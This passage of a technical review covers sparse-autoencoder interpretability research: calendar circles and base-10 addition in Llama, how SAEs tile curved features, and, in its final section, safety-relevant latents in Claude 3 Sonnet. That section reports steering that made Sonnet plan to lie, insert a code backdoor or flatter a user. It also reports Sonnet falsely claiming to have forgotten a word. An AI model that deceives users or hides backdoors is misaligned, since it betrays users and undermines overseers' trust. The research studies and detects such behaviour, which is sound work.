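The number representation at layer 18 also contains circles, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 6 is at 216. These angles add up to 504 degrees, which is equivalent to 144, the position of any number that ends in 4. The circles with longer periods separate 14 from 4 and 24. Feucht and colleagues found these circles with linear probes trained on ordinary sums, then used the same probes to steer the calendar answers. For "four months after March", setting the total to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June, and such edits usually had the predicted effect. But they had to be ten times the normal strength, which suggests that the model also represents the total in other ways.

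Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. The researchers selected them because their outputs align closely with the directions for the answer in ordinary sums. The neurons fall into groups, each handling one of the periods. When the researchers set all 28 to zero, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, accuracy was 86%. When they applied the same selection rule to months, they found 16 neurons, all among the 28.

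Some of the neurons have simple roles. One responds to the sum of an odd and an even number, for instance, and another to the sum of two even numbers. Setting these two neurons to zero made the model more likely to choose an answer next to the correct one.

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models. They tested only addition, not subtraction questions such as "four months before July".

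### Why the earlier interventions still hold

Engels and colleagues moved a day to a new position on the circle, and the model's answer changed to match. This seems to conflict with base-10 addition only if we read it as showing that the model adds by moving around the circle.

They made their edits at the token for the starting day, before the model copies that day to the end of the prompt at around layers 15 to 17. The addition that Feucht and colleagues describe comes next, at the last token in layer 18. In Llama-3.1-8B, they could find the calendar circle for the starting day at that day's token throughout the layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

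The model appears to use the calendar circle to identify the starting day, do the addition in a different representation, and represent the answer on a calendar circle again. Changing Monday to Thursday on the first circle makes the later steps start from Thursday, so for "two days from" the model adds 2 to 4 instead of to 1 and answers Saturday. Rotating Thursday by two days would also give Saturday, so the 2024 edits could not distinguish the two methods. The sweep across the whole plane could not distinguish them either. It showed that the answer depended mainly on the angle, but a model that only looked up the nearest day would produce the same result.

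Base-10 addition also helps explain why, in the earlier results, models that could answer calendar questions failed at the same sums in modular notation. Llama-3.1-8B fails at them too, which would be surprising if it had a working circuit for addition modulo 7. Mistral's failure on every question about seven days from a given day would also be consistent with base-10 addition, since those totals always exceed seven, but Feucht and colleagues did not examine Mistral.

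### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that the weekdays in their plots mostly sat at the corners of a heptagon, leaving the rest of the circle empty. To see whether a model could fill the gaps, they wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activation vectors from layer 30 of Mistral 7B. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. The researchers concluded that Mistral can place intermediate times in the expected positions on the circle, but they did not test whether the model uses those positions.

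Gupta and colleagues examined the gaps in October 2026, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average positions of the seven days at layer 2. Using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the weekday's activation around the ring in equal steps and measured the effect in later layers. Steps between two days changed those layers much more than steps near a day, which had little effect. A map of the surrounding plane showed seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, stretching outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

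The pattern's strength depends on the model and on the direction of the change. For changes along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between the days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 for Mistral and only 1.3 for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. For changes in all directions taken together, the ratio was 1.12 for Llama and 1.30 for Mistral, and GPT-2 XL showed almost no difference.

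Gupta and colleagues interpret the spokes as seven separate states. They rely on earlier findings that a model's normal activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect, but they acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand why such regions exist. The result shows that later layers largely sort positions on the ring into seven days. Ordinary text might still sometimes put an activation between two days, so they tested that separately.

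#### Times of day

They gave the model sentences of the form "It was 9 pm on Monday" with 22 different hours and all seven days. Later hours moved a day towards the next one, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted days by about as much. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday ring, so the model does represent the time of day but stores it mostly elsewhere.

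The strongest evidence against reading the ring as continuous time is a steering test, because it compares directions inside and outside the ring by their effect on what the model predicts. The researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the model's predicted hour. Moving the weekday up to halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by about a minute. A change of equal size in a direction outside the ring, found by comparing late and early phrases, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

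#### Uncertainty and ordinary text

A position between Monday and Tuesday could also reflect the model's uncertainty about which day is correct. Gupta and colleagues tried sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the sentences became less certain, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the ring towards the other day. They found this with several kinds of wording, but the spokes for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly.

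For a broader search, they took almost 50,000 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a weekday. They used about a third to fit the weekday plane and analysed the rest. At first the gaps between days seemed well filled, since the points for a single weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart.

The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays. The earlier text shifted all seven days together without rotating the ring. After the researchers subtracted the average of the seven versions from each version, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven distinct clusters remained. The apparent in-between positions had mostly come from this common shift.

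#### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, reported results that seem to favour a continuous ring. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for all questions with the same answer. When they moved the activation from Monday to Thursday along a curve through the seven averages, the model's most probable answer passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line across the middle, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days.

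Their curve is much closer to the output than the ring at layer 2. The model has worked out most of the answer by layer 28, and few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a sharp one. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on the same questions and again found smooth changes when they steered the answer at layer 28, but the answer changed in steps when they steered the starting day at layer 2. In-between positions on the late curve may therefore represent probability split between two answers. That would make the curve useful for controlling the model's output, but it wouldn't show that the model has a concept of the time between two days.

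The case against continuity is strong for the seven weekday names in Llama and weaker for other circles. Gupta and colleagues studied only text that names a weekday, and they note that a concept with seven separate values is especially likely to produce separate states. In the plane that Engels and colleagues found with an SAE in Mistral, the word "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday. Months may leave fewer gaps than weekdays. When Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 dates as a single word, the dates formed the continuous curves that their theory predicts. That result comes from word embeddings, so it is still unknown whether a language model uses positions between months.

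### What survives of the original claim

Several groups have reproduced the finding that models arrange weekdays and months in a circle in calendar order, and there is now a mathematical account of why this happens. The claim that models use the plane of this circle to identify the day a question starts from has also held up.

The stronger claim, that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, now looks wrong for Llama-3.1-8B, which does addition using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The suggestion that the weekday circle represents continuous time now has little support. The SAE search could show how the points were arranged but not what the model did with them, so neither correction shows a mistake in the search.

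Because the month circle can be calculated from word counts, it is partly a discovery about English rather than about the model. If an embedding trained only on pairs of neighbouring words has the circle, then the circle is not evidence that a language model understands the calendar or reasons about it. The SAE's part in the discovery is also less remarkable, since researchers could have found the circle in word2vec a decade earlier.

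But the counts don't determine what a particular model contains. In the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained, the same text produced a circle only when space was limited. Researchers had to look inside GPT-2 and Mistral to learn that they contain this regularity, and inside Llama to learn at which token and in which layers it matters. The prediction also came after the circles were found. Karkada and colleagues cite the circles that Engels and colleagues found as part of what they wanted their theory to explain, so the theory does not show that anyone expected the circles in 2024.

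The circle is therefore a real but modest finding about these models. Base-10 addition was arguably more surprising, because the known circles had led researchers to expect something else and nothing in word counts suggests it. Feucht and colleagues found base-10 addition with supervised searches and patching, without an SAE.

Such theories may also change how researchers look for these shapes. Storan and colleagues extended the account to other symmetries and used the way Bach's chorales use chords to calculate how the chords should be arranged. They got the circle of fifths, which musicians have long known, and a model trained on chord sequences had the same arrangement. When a theory can predict the shape, an SAE search is most useful for finding structure that departs from that prediction.

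## How sparse autoencoders divide curved structures among many latents

An SAE's decoder can only add up fixed directions, yet SAEs led researchers to the weekday and month circles. By varying in strength, two latents with neighbouring directions can together produce every point between them, and a chain of such pairs can follow a curve. Anyone who examines the latents one at a time will miss the curve, because each latent looks like a detector for a narrow range of values.

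*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. Some texts, such as old emails, break every line at a fixed width, so the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains to predict the breaks. The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with a dictionary of 10 million latents. On one word of a test prompt, they noticed a latent that fired when the line held 35 to 55 characters and another that fired at 45 to 65. They then averaged every latent's activity at each character count and found ten such latents.

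The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of its variance. The ten latents, two or three of which are active at a time, reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. A description of any single latent would accurately mention a position in the line but would not reveal the curve.

The latents were still a better starting point than labels. The researchers had first tried probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They identified the right quantity from the latents, then used labelled counts to map the curve.

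### Why extra latents pay

A latent's strength can't be negative, so the natural way to cover a circle is with four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. They rebuild the whole circle exactly, with at most two firing on any point. As the earlier circle example showed, a larger set of evenly spaced latents does the same with less total strength, but the further reduction soon becomes small. Going from four latents to eight lowers the average sparsity penalty by 17%, and going from eight to 24 lowers it by only another 5%. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with four, eight and 24 latents on a circle, and the latents settled on shorter arcs as their number grew.

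*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a more general result. Suppose a feature's values fill a sphere in two or more dimensions, and the dictionary already has a full set of axes for it. Adding any other direction within the same subspace then lowers the loss, as long as the penalty is not too heavy.

The proof does not cover SAEs that keep only the K largest strengths, since they have no penalty to lower. In these SAEs, splitting a feature can reduce error when too few latents can be active at once. If only one latent can fire for each point on a circle of radius 1, keeping the error below 0.1 at every point takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.05 takes 63. If two can fire, four latents represent every point exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi show that for a d-dimensional feature with only k latents available at a time,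 the number of latents needed grows at least as fast as (1/error)^((d − k)/k).

Their experiment on artificial data fits this. Each input combined four features with known dimensions, and the dictionary had 4,096 latents. When 64 latents could be active at once, the SAE used about two per dimension: 2 for a one-dimensional feature, 8 for a four-dimensional one and 32 for a 16-dimensional one. When only 32 could be active at once, the SAE used 647 latents for 16-dimensional features and captured less than half of their variance, but it still used 8 for four-dimensional features.

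### When a curve crowds out rare features

Michaud and colleagues asked whether an SAE might keep using more latents to represent a common curved feature instead of learning rare features. They modeled training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features to minimize the average loss.

A sparse autoencoder may add another latent to a common curve instead of representing a rare feature, because doing so can reduce the average loss more. Suppose a curve is present on one token in ten, and one more latent would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The average reduction over all tokens is 0.0001. Giving a latent to a rare feature present on one token in 100,000 might reduce the loss there by 0.9, but the average reduction is only 0.000009, about one-eleventh as much.

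Whether curves keep taking up latents as dictionaries grow depends on two rates. In the model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curve with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is greater than α, adding latents to a curve soon reduces the loss less than using them for new features, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, the number grows more slowly than the dictionary. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and all the others were simple directions. With β well below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

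Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way. For the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, and an SAE could devote 10,000 latents to some of these spheres without the loss levelling off. Their speculative estimates of α range from 0.07 to 0.7, which would put such shapes in the harmful regime. The highest estimates, which come from how often latents in Gemma Scope fire, are doubtful because the measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 would make α negative under the model's own formula.

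The strongest evidence against the problem came from shapes with a varying radius. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. For a circle, that means four latents, one for each direction along the two axes. This is probably because a latent that fires on only a short arc needs an offset in the encoder to cancel weaker matches, and the right offset depends on the radius. The four axis latents need no offset, so they work at every radius. Features in real models vary in strength, and Engels and colleagues thought that the weekday circle was closer to a cone.

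Michaud and colleagues also looked in real dictionaries for latents crowded onto the same curve, which should have nearly parallel directions. Nearly parallel latents were rare in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and in the one they inspected, the closest neighbours of the most crowded latents never fired. They were more common in a dictionary for the image model InceptionV1, but those latents may just be duplicates.

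### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied how trained SAEs divide curves. In their terms, an SAE *captures* a curve if a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds all of it. The group may be no larger than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which is two for a circle. An SAE *tiles* a curve if different latents cover different stretches. *Dilution* is a mixed regime in which several redundant latents with heavily overlapping ranges fire at each point, but no small group rebuilds the whole curve.

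The limit for capture is a little too strict for ordinary SAEs. Two latents with non-negative strengths can cover only part of a circle centred on the origin, so a realistic minimum is three or four. Only a large excess over the limit would therefore be meaningful.

Their synthetic benchmark has 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, each in its own subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point is the sum of four points, each from a different shape. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 of them to be active at once. They then measured how much of each shape a group of latents of the permitted size could reconstruct.

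Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared the same latents, and with many more, redundant latents fired at every point. Four is surprisingly low, because the shapes occupy between two and three dimensions on average, so four shapes should need about ten latents. In a separate analysis of which latents fire together, the groups were cleanest with 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to the expected number.

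Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, using five designs and either 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They tested concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years. As they added latents to a concept's group, the reconstruction kept improving long after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the concept occupies. They conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime.

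For example, the activation vectors for years form a helix, but dividing it among latents hides that shape. Most of the SAEs have some latents that fire on years with a particular final digit and others that carry information about the decade. Someone who examined these latents one at a time would find "years ending in 7" or "the 1980s" and have no reason to suspect a helix.

The SAEs have latents that each favour one day of the week. This may be the right description, since Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states in an early layer of the same model instead of a continuous ring.

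### Searching for latents that fire together

If an SAE spreads a curve over many latents, researchers need a way to find the group without already knowing the concept. In 2024, Engels and colleagues searched for such groups by clustering latents with similar directions, which works only if the SAE has divided the curve finely enough. Eight latents around a circle would pass the cut-off they used for Mistral, but four would not, so the search would miss the circle.

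Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 when it fires and −1 when it does not, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i fires overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j once the model has accounted for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The search ignores the sign because latents that jointly span a plane fire together, while latents for distant stretches of one curve do not. It groups latents with strong links and keeps groups whose activity occupies only a few dimensions. This last check matters because unrelated alternatives, such as latents for French and German, also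 exclude each other.

To compare ways of grouping latents, the researchers used labels to pick the three best latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising links separated the three concepts clearly, and so did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does. Similarity of direction failed to separate them. The test used only nine latents and does not show that the more elaborate Ising method is needed.

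When the researchers applied the search to a whole dictionary, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, all of which they had already examined with labelled data. They also found a group that they present as new, which tracks uncertainty in scientific writing, in particular the degree of measurement error and imprecision. They describe the arrangement of colours on a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it, as new too, but they found that shape by choosing colours and plotting the activation vectors.

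The uncertainty group is the better candidate for a discovery made by an SAE, because nobody specified the concept in advance. The concept is familiar to any scientist, so the finding is at most unexpected. The evidence that the model uses it is also weaker than for the circles, because the steering experiments covered temperature, age, years, colours and weekdays, but not uncertainty.

Grouping latents after training is unreliable when concepts tend to occur together. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested two other grouping methods on artificial data. The recovered groups explained 60% and 65% of the variance in each concept's contribution when concepts occurred independently, but 41% and 59% when some concepts were correlated. They had also tried a search similar to the Ising method on SAEs for image models, with little success.

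### Building the group into the tool

Dalili and Mahdavi build the groups into the SAE itself. Their subspace-aware SAE gives each unit a small set of directions, usually six or eight, instead of one. A unit's strength is the length of its coordinate vector, and only the strongest units stay active. A unit can use several of its directions and still count as one active unit, so there is less advantage in dividing a plane among separate units.

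They tested this on the months in layer 8 of Mistral 7B and compared the new dictionary with the ordinary one from the 2024 search. In the ordinary dictionary, the 12 leading latents accounted for 28% of the activity among latents selected for responding to month names. In the new one, two groups accounted for 67%, and the average positions of the months within the leading group formed a complete ring in calendar order.

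The main improvement is that the ring is easier to find. The new SAE kept the directions together, so a researcher who opened the leading group would see all twelve months at once. It did not use fewer directions than the 12 latents, since two groups of eight contain 16.

Removing the leading month group's subspace from the activation vector lowered the probability that Mistral would name a month from 86% to 41%. This shows that the subspace matters for producing month names in general, but the experiment did not test whether the ring determines *which* month.

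A test on GPT-2 addresses that question more directly. For ten families of concepts, including weekdays, colours and countries, the researchers tried to identify which member was present using at most six directions. They succeeded 86% of the time with one group and 69% with latents from the best ordinary SAE. However, reconstruction was slightly worse with the groups, and automated descriptions predicted their activity less well. One group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which is hard to summarise in a phrase.

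In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) developed a similar tool, mainly for image models. Researchers had long known of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines at particular angles, and later found SAE latents that fill the gaps between those angles. One group in the new tool covers every angle, and Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate latents were an artefact of the SAE.

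Grouping does not fully solve the problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten copies of this tool on artificial shapes and found that it still split some of them, nearly always into two groups. Each shape fell into a single group in at least one of the ten runs, so none was impossible to recover. The tool also sometimes combined three unrelated straight features into one three-dimensional group. A tool designed to find planes may therefore identify planes that the model does not have, much as an ordinary SAE represents a curve as separate directions.

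### Telling a curve from absorption

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved structure explains several reported problems with SAEs, including unstable dictionaries and ineffective steering with single latents. Dalili and Mahdavi similarly argue that it explains feature splitting. Splitting can also occur without a curve, as in the blue-square example. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as the same phenomenon, in which several latents share one straight feature.

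In simple experiments, absorption and tiling can each occur without the other. Chanin and colleagues produced absorption using perpendicular features and no curve. Michaud and colleagues produced tiling on a circle, where there was no general feature to absorb. How much each mechanism contributes in real models remains unknown.

Dalili and Mahdavi varied the number of directions per group in their GPT-2 experiments, which offers a clue to what causes the gaps in general latents. Wider groups should close the gaps if curves and planes cause them, but should help less if the cause is that one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". The table gives average absorption for dictionaries with 12,288 directions.

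| Active directions per token | First letters, groups of 2 | First letters, groups of 6 | Concept families, groups of 2 | Concept families, groups of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 19.3% | 7.9% |
| 60 | 15.4% | 15.9% | 29.2% | 5.5% |
| 120 | 12.3% | 15.1% | 51.4% | 25.5% |
| 240 | 17.8% | 14.8% | 78.9% | 36.6% |

Wider groups reduced absorption by at least half for families such as weekdays and colours, but made no consistent difference for first letters. This is consistent with the two kinds of concept having different problems, but the researchers also scored them differently. For families, they scored each group as a whole, which gives a wide group more chances to include the missing information, while for first letters they scored each direction separately. Scoring both kinds of concept in both ways would make the comparison much more informative.

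Curves can account for only some of the instability between training runs. Paulo and Belrose set their threshold for a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7. If two runs each place four evenly spaced latents on a circle, every latent has a partner within 45 degrees, which gives a similarity of at least 0.707. With eight latents the minimum is 0.92. Latents from runs that only divided the circle at different points would therefore pass their test on decoder directions. Latents could fail it if the shape had three or more dimensions, where the best match between two sets of axes can be as low as 0.58, or if one run gave the curve more latents than the other.

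Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAE designs recover very similar layouts for a given curve, even when their individual latents do not match. This supports their explanation for the concepts they tested, but it does not show how many unstable latents belong to curves. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most unstable latents respond to rare surface patterns in text, which are not obvious candidates for curved structure.

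Examining the narrow latents in a family would directly test whether they result from absorption or from tiling a curve. If they result from absorption, each latent's direction should contain part of the general feature, and removing that part should remove the latent's effect on the general concept, as it did for "short". If they tile a curve, their activity should rise and fall in a consistent order, with overlap mainly between neighbours, and retraining should move the boundaries but leave the subspace in place. Varying the strength of features would not separate the two explanations, because it weakens both absorption and tiling.

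The character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that a family of latents can tile a curve and also split for a reason other than tiling. Gurnee and colleagues found the same family in dictionaries of different sizes, and the splitting they report follows the maximum line width rather than the character count. If tiling alone caused splitting, larger dictionaries should mainly cut the curve into shorter arcs.

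## Safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Weekdays, first letters and line lengths are convenient test cases because researchers can check them against a known answer. Some of the best-known SAE latents represent vaguer concepts, such as deception, flattery and secrecy. Templeton and colleagues reported these in Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. The team's expectations had little effect on what the dictionaries learned, but they had a large effect on which latents the team studied and some effect on how it named them.

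### What the dictionaries learned

The activation vectors came from the residual stream at the middle layer of the finished model that customers used. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output. It has fewer numbers per token than the model has neurons, so an SAE for it takes less compute to train. Using the stream may also help with features that a model builds up over several layers, because the stream adds the pieces together.

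The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on text similar to part of Sonnet's training data. The dictionaries were not trained on images or on conversations between a user and an assistant, yet some latents responded to both. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on photographs of the bridge. It was also the most active latent, on average, in the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek.

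Other latents were more abstract. One fired on the names of computer functions that add numbers, including a function that added only by calling another. When the researchers raised this latent to five times its highest natural strength, Sonnet described a multiplication function as adding its inputs, and gave its result for 1 and 2 as 3.

The SAE was trained without labels for pictures, languages or types of function, so these generalisations are good evidence that its latents track more than particular words.

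### Known concepts without a latent

To measure how much the dictionaries covered, the researchers tested them on families of familiar concepts. They gave Sonnet a short prompt for each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A latent described as "mid-20th century physicists" would not count as a latent for Feynman, but one described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify.

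Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the text. For example, chemical elements almost always had one if they were mentioned frequently, but not if they were rare in the text.

The researchers measured how a concept's frequency related to its chance of having its own latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four families: elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. A latent counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

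| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired in the sample | Live latents | Approximate frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents, more than 80 times as many as the largest one had. The count of live latents is approximate, because some latents counted as dead may only fire rarely. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

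Because the SAE's training text resembled Sonnet's, the researchers could not tell which of the two determined whether a concept got a latent. If it was the SAE's text, adding more text on a subject should help its concepts get latents. The reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

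These gaps limit what anyone can conclude from failing to find a dangerous concept in a dictionary, especially one that is rare in ordinary text. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic described the latents as a small subset of the concepts Sonnet had learned, and said that finding all the concepts with the same method would take far more computing power than it took to train the model.

### Five safety-relevant latents

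The researchers steered Sonnet on every token, including those in the user's message. The table describes five of the latents they highlighted.

| Latent | Dictionary | What activates it | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 1 million | Security vulnerabilities; pictures of people getting past security measures | At 5 times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a program with a memory error that can be a security risk |
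| Backdoors | 34 million | Discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a system); pictures of hidden cameras, hidden recorders and jewellery concealing a USB drive | Sonnet put a backdoor in its code and labelled it openly as one |
| Sycophantic praise | 1 million | Extravagant compliments | At 5 times its maximum, Sonnet called a user a genius for inventing "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 1 million | Covert or discreet conduct | At 5 times its maximum, Sonnet planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret |
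| Biding time | 34 million | People who hide their strength or intentions until the right moment | No separate result reported |

Without steering, Sonnet wrote the program correctly and told the user that the saying about roses was old. The researchers say that the latents for deception and power-seeking seem to cause matching behaviour, but the example they show is of secrecy. The evidence for the "biding time" latent is therefore mostly the text that activates it, such as stories about people who wait years for revenge.

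Templeton and colleagues usually had to set latents above their natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because several related latents are normally active together, whereas steering changes only one. At around 100 times their natural maximum, Sonnet typically produced nonsense. The experiments therefore put the model in a state it may never reach on its own, and they do not show that Sonnet uses the secrecy latent when it lies.

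The researchers also tested whether a simpler method using labelled examples would have worked as well. They took seven cases in which steering with a latent had succeeded and the latent had been easy to find. For each concept, they averaged the activation vectors for one or two examples that contained it, subtracted the average for examples that did not, and steered with the difference. This worked about as well as the latent in two cases, including gender bias, but had no useful effect in the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code.

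That result favours the SAE when examples are scarce. However, the researchers chose cases where the SAE had already worked, and they note that other methods might match or beat it with more examples.

### How the researchers chose them

Eight members of the team found the safety-relevant latents, mostly by starting with a concept and writing prompts about it. The most active latents on a single prompt often responded to punctuation or particular words, so the researchers learned to use sets of prompts. They kept latents that fired on every prompt about the concept and discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts without it.

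The unsafe-code latent was found with a classifier trained to distinguish secure from vulnerable code using the latents' activity, which made it close to an ordinary linear probe. Such a classifier would pick out the most useful latents for the task even if none of them represented vulnerabilities as such, so its choice is weak evidence for the latent's name. The latent's response to pictures of people evading security checks is better evidence, because the labelled examples were all code and could not have trained the classifier to select for that response.

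Once an SAE is trained, a few prompts are often enough to find such a latent. But the researchers were searching for concepts they already had in mind, and they expected the model to represent them. They point out that Sonnet's training data must have included countless stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots, and that models can show the same behaviours when users get around their safety training. They were interested in being able to find such latents at scale and intervene on them.

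Most of the safety-relevant latents were therefore label-free but not unexpected. The unsafe-code latent was label-free only during training.

Some searches were more likely to find unexpected latents because they started from the model's behaviour. In one, the researchers asked Sonnet how to make an illegal drug and estimated how much each latent pushed it towards the word "cannot". The largest contribution came from a general latent that responds to drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. A search only for latents about drugs could easily have missed it.

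In another experiment, researchers asked Sonnet open questions such as "How do you feel?" and listed the latents that fired strongly on these questions but not on a similar one about the weather. The twelve latents listed included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, an AI that escapes human control, and people who insincerely say they are fine. Others were more mundane, such as those for quotation marks, negation and service work.

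The researchers infer that Sonnet's representation of itself as an assistant draws on familiar stories about AI. They warn against concluding more than this, since a latent for dangerous AI could be active because the model is about to say that it is harmless. Latents for ghosts and confinement were active although the prompts mentioned neither, so this result depended less on a prior guess than the search for deception did. It is weak evidence about what the latents do, because a list of active latents doesn't show which of them affect the answer.

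### The latent for internal conflict

The clearest example of a latent that the researchers had not set out to find came from a case study of dishonesty. They asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. A model like Sonnet cannot erase a word from the conversation it is reading. The researchers then looked at which latents were active just before Sonnet's final answer and noticed one that responds to internal conflicts and dilemmas. The examples that activate it most strongly include people who feel torn and a writer with mixed feelings about a legal case.

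When the researchers fixed this latent at twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. The secrecy and sycophancy experiments used larger increases. The researchers write that they might not have predicted this latent's activity, and they present finding it anyway as an advantage of a method that does not require a list of concepts.

This is much better evidence of an unexpected finding than a search for "deception" would be, because the researchers started with a behaviour. Other researchers have since used a similar approach on misbehaviour whose cause was unknown. Still, the team chose a prompt it knew would produce a false answer, and someone had to pick this latent from perhaps hundreds of others active at the same point. A dilemma is also easy to notice in a model that is saying something untrue.

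The steering result does not establish that conflict caused the false claim. The latent was already active when Sonnet claimed to have forgotten the word, so its natural activity did not prevent the claim. Raising a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. Many changes might have the same effect, since the word was still in the conversation and Sonnet only had to repeat it. Setting the conflict latent to zero, and repeating both tests on other false claims, would better show whether it plays a particular role in dishonesty.

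The name "internal conflict" may also suggest too much. According to Anthropic, nearby latents concern relationship breakups, divided loyalties, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". The latent could have been responding to the tension between an impossible instruction and the wish to comply, as a reader might respond to tension in a story, so the experiment doesn't show that Sonnet felt torn.

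Templeton and colleagues give another reason to avoid starting from a list of concepts. Researchers studying a model trained on moves in the board game Othello first used probes to look for black and white pieces, but the model represented each piece as belonging to the current player or to the opponent. An SAE would not have started with the wrong labels. However, the paper also cites a report in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features in such a model, so starting without labels does not guarantee finding the right features.

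### What the names suggest

An appendix to the study lists about 90 safety-relevant latents with short descriptions, mostly written by Claude. The main text calls one of them "treacherous turns", a term in AI safety for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The appendix describes the same latent as firing on people who reveal their true goals after some triggering event. That description better fits the latent's strongest examples, which include companies that add advertising once they dominate a market and a prosecutor who might go back on a promise. Readers who saw only the name in the main text might think the SAE had found a plan for an AI takeover.

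The name of the backdoor latent may instead be too narrow. The latent also responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive, which suggests that it represents something like covert access or surveillance, including backdoors in code. This link between software and physical objects is perhaps the most surprising finding about the five latents in the table. However, the researchers selected the pictures by hand, so the examples do not show how consistently the latent responds to concealed devices.

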